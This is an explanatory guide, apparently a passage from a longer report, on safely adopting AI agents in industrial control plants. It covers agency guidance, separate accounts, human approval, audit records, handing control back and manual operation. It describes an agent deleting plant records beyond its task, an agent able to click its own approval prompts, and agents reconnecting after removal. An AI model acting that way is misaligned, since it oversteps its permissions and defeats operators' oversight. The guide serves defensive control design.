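The agencies recommend testing in an order much like the first two stages above. Engineers start with simple tests because they can repeat them quickly, then move to more realistic equipment, including hardware in the loop. The agencies say the AI system should enter production only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. They give no figure for this, so each owner has to choose an error rate and work out the number of trials.

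The agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions because the models can be unreliable. A model can invent a plausible reading or explanation, and an operator who acts on it may damage equipment or create an unsafe condition. The agencies do not say exactly what counts as a safety decision. Raising a trip limit clearly counts, and choosing a reactor temperature close to that limit arguably does too, because a small error would trigger the trip.

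CISA and its partners recommend different human oversight for passive and active systems. Staff can put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. With an active system, a problem can grow before operators notice it, so the agencies urge caution. If AI is changing control logic, they want points where a person must step in, for example when a reading crosses a threshold or a second sensor disagrees.

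The agencies also want the system to fail "gracefully", with control reverting to conventional automation or to people. Owners' safety and incident procedures should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

### Whose account the agent uses

An agent with write access needs its own account, which should allow only approved commands. Operators can then suspend the agent without locking out the engineers. If several agents work together, each needs a separate account so that operators can tell which one issued a command, such as opening a valve.

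An agent's permissions tend to grow. For example, someone may give it access to another database for an investigation, and nobody removes the access afterwards. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* lists this "privilege creep" among the dangers covered by the May 2026 guidance on agents from US, Australian and other agencies. A simple remedy is to remove unused permissions every few months.

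According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the May guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. The guidance covers agents in IT environments, and NSA (2026) presents it as a guide to the risks of agents in critical infrastructure, including defence. Applied strictly to a plant, this advice would rule out write access to most important equipment. An owner who grants narrow access anyway accepts more risk than the agencies recommend and should record why.

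An agent can also reach a control system without anyone connecting it on purpose. Engineers use their laptops to open SCADA screens and remote maintenance sessions. As Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* explains, an AI agent on such a laptop works inside the engineer's logged-in session with the same permissions. In a hypothetical example from the column, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop faster, and the agent deletes large files that appear unused, including plant production records on a shared drive.

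The control system would record that deletion, or a changed setpoint, under the engineer's name. Approval prompts give little protection here, because an agent that can move the mouse may be able to click "approve" itself. Owners can keep agents off any machine that reaches the control network and require approval from a separate device. They also need to check ordinary office software for agents, since a vendor may add one in an update.

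Unregistered agents make real attacks harder to spot. In August 2026, five US agencies warned in NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write tools against Siemens PLCs in sectors including energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing. The agencies judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and warned that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time such work requires. Laboratory results support that warning. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight test scenarios run by the consultancy Booz Allen.

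In December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using autonomous AI tools against critical infrastructure and government since at least October. People still direct these campaigns, according to Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026).

The August advisory tells defenders to keep PLCs off the internet and to look for configuration changes without a work order and connections that seem automated. An engineer's unregistered agent could produce both signs. Security staff might then spend hours investigating a harmless agent or, worse, get used to such alerts and dismiss a real intruder. An approved agent should therefore connect from a known machine and attach a work-order or decision number to every change.

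### What a supervisor can catch

An operator who supervises a good agent sees very few errors. If the agent makes ten proposals a shift and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator will approve safe proposals for about 100 shifts, on average, before a dangerous one appears. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it.

The owner can measure how well supervision works by planting wrong proposals that software will block even if the operator approves them. An operator who catches 10 out of 20 provides little protection, and even one who catches all 20 could be missing up to 14% of similar errors, by the same reasoning as for the agent's trials. Operators should know that some proposals are deliberately wrong, or they may feel tricked and stop trusting the system for the wrong reason.

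To check a proposal properly, an operator needs information that does not come from the agent. The agencies suggest training staff to use other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. At the town's tank, an operator might compare the reported level with the pump's running time, or phone someone who can look at the gauge. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, the operator can check the proposal for consistency but cannot tell whether it is true.

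Even a careful operator can run out of time to check an agent's proposals. Suppose a fault leaves the pumps running at four tanks, and all four high-level alarms sound at once, 30 minutes before the tanks' trips act. If the agent needs 5 minutes to prepare its proposals and the operator needs 10 minutes to check each one, the approvals will come after 15, 25, 35 and 45 minutes. The last two will be too late. An owner therefore has to calculate approval time for the worst plausible group of faults. The default when nobody answers must also be safe, because proposals will often go unanswered in a real emergency.

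False alarms take up the same operator's time. The agencies advise comparing a system's false alarm rate with how often real faults occur. Suppose an agent checks a pump every five minutes, and a fault is present in one check in 1,000. The agent detects 95% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. In 10,000 checks, or about five weeks, it gives 9 or 10 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. An operator who gets three false alarms a day from one pump will soon stop checking them.

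An agent can reduce an operator's load by grouping related alarms, as several tools for grid operators are meant to do, but a wrong grouping might hide an important alarm. Fixed software should always show alarms that call for an operator to act before a trip, regardless of the agent's assessment.

### Records that explain a decision

After a bad command, investigators need to know what the agent read, what it did and who approved it. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct this. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) makes a similar complaint about industrial incidents, whether or not they involve AI. Lee has a commercial interest in saying so because he runs Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks. However, Olympic's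 shared login at Bellingham shows how an ordinary gap in the records can hamper an investigation.

For each decision, the record should contain:

- the readings and text the agent received, with the time of each reading
- the versions of the model, prompt and tools
- the proposal, any rejected earlier attempts and the validator's verdict
- the name of anyone who approved it, and what the approval screen showed
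- the command the controller received, and later sensor readings

The recorded readings must be the ones the agent had, because a SCADA value can be a minute out of date. All the clocks must also agree, or investigators may be unable to tell whether a valve closed before or after the agent's command.

The agent's own explanation also belongs in the record, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model generates it the same way as any other text, and it can be wrong. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

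An owner can test the records by picking one decision a month and asking an engineer to reconstruct it without using the agent. Good records also provide cases to replay on the next model version.

### Handing control back

Stopping an agent does not make the process safe, because the plant keeps the agent's last settings. Suppose the agent lowers the tank's setpoint to 1.5 metres in the evening, when electricity is expensive, and is due to restore it at midnight. If somebody stops the agent at 11 p.m., the PLC keeps the level near 1.5 metres, and the town starts the morning with half its usual reserve. If the agent had switched a pump to manual and started it, the pump would keep running.

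An operator can remove the agent in this order:

1. Block its commands at the write path, so that nothing new can reach the equipment.
2. List every setting that differs from its approved value, all equipment in manual, and any sequence that the agent has left half finished.
3. Transfer control to a conventional controller, or to a trained crew.
4. Confirm on an independent display that the process is responding.
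5. Return the settings to their approved values gradually.

The second step is hard to do in a hurry, so the software on the write path should keep the list up to date. Engineers can also program the PLC to give each of the agent's temporary settings an expiry time. The tank's setpoint would then return to 3 metres unless the agent renewed its request every hour, even if the agent, its server and the network had all failed.

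The transfer to a conventional controller can itself disturb the process. Suppose the agent runs a variable-speed pump directly while a standby controller calculates what it would do. That controller sets the speed to

speed = *K* · (setpoint − level) + *I*

where *I* is a correction that grows for as long as the level stays below the setpoint. The standby controller has no influence on the pump, so if the agent deliberately keeps the level low, *I* can grow until the calculated speed is 100%. If the pump is running at 60% when the operator switches over, it jumps to full speed, and the sudden change may cause a pressure surge in the pipe.

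Engineers avoid the jump by setting *I* at the moment of transfer so that the formula gives the pump's present speed:

*I* = present speed − *K* · (setpoint − level)

With the level 0.2 metres too low and a *K* of 50 percentage points per metre, *I* is 60 − 10 = 50%. The controller then starts at 50 + 10 = 60% and changes the speed from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. If the agent's last command is dangerous, for example because the pump is running dry, the operator should stop the pump at once instead of using bumpless transfer.

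CISA and its partners want owners to set thresholds at which the plant automatically stops using the AI. Fixed software or a person should control when the agent is removed, and the agent must not be able to reconnect itself.

Removing an agent permanently takes more work. Staff have to delete its accounts, passwords and firewall openings, and find any other software that depended on its output. They may have to do this with little notice. Lee advises owners to ask what would happen if an AI supplier disappeared overnight, and to get commitments about continuity in advance.

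### Running a plant by hand

If the conventional controllers still work, losing the agent may only make the process somewhat less efficient. A cyberattack or server failure that also disables the central control system is far worse, because people then have to run the process by hand.

Few plants appear ready to run for long without their central control systems. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners and published the results in November 2026. Only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). A further 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

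The work involved helps to explain these answers. Suppose the town's tank rises a metre an hour with the pump on and falls half a metre an hour with it off. To keep the level between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, somebody has to start and stop the pump once every three hours, which makes 32 operations in 48 hours. Ten such tanks would need 320 operations, perhaps at sites several kilometres apart.

SANS also surveyed security executives. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62% expected it to run on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026) cautions in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not state how many executives responded. Seven security vendors sponsored the research, and the answers are estimates. Even so, a plant whose practitioners do not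 know whether they could run it by hand should not count manual operation as a safeguard for its agent.

Hinton reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. According to Zorz, only 58% of programmes require plant managers and frontline staff to attend exercises, although they would have to turn the valves in an incident. In 68% of organisations, losing one or two experienced people would delay the response to an incident or put it at serious risk.

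An agent could make this worse over time. The joint guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. New operators who have only ever approved an agent's proposals may never learn those skills. An owner can schedule regular shifts without the agent, and occasional ones without SCADA, while experienced staff are present to help. The owner can also use the shifts without the agent to check whether the plant runs better with it.

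Official advice is now to plan for interruptions much longer than 48 hours. CISA's CI Fortify programme asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual control, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In its version of the advice, ASD's ACSC (2026) notes that physically isolating vital systems is likely to trigger manual processes. Isolation would cut off any agent that runs in the cloud, probably during an attack, when operators are busiest. An owner should therefore employ enough trained people to run the plant without the agent for as long as the isolation might last.
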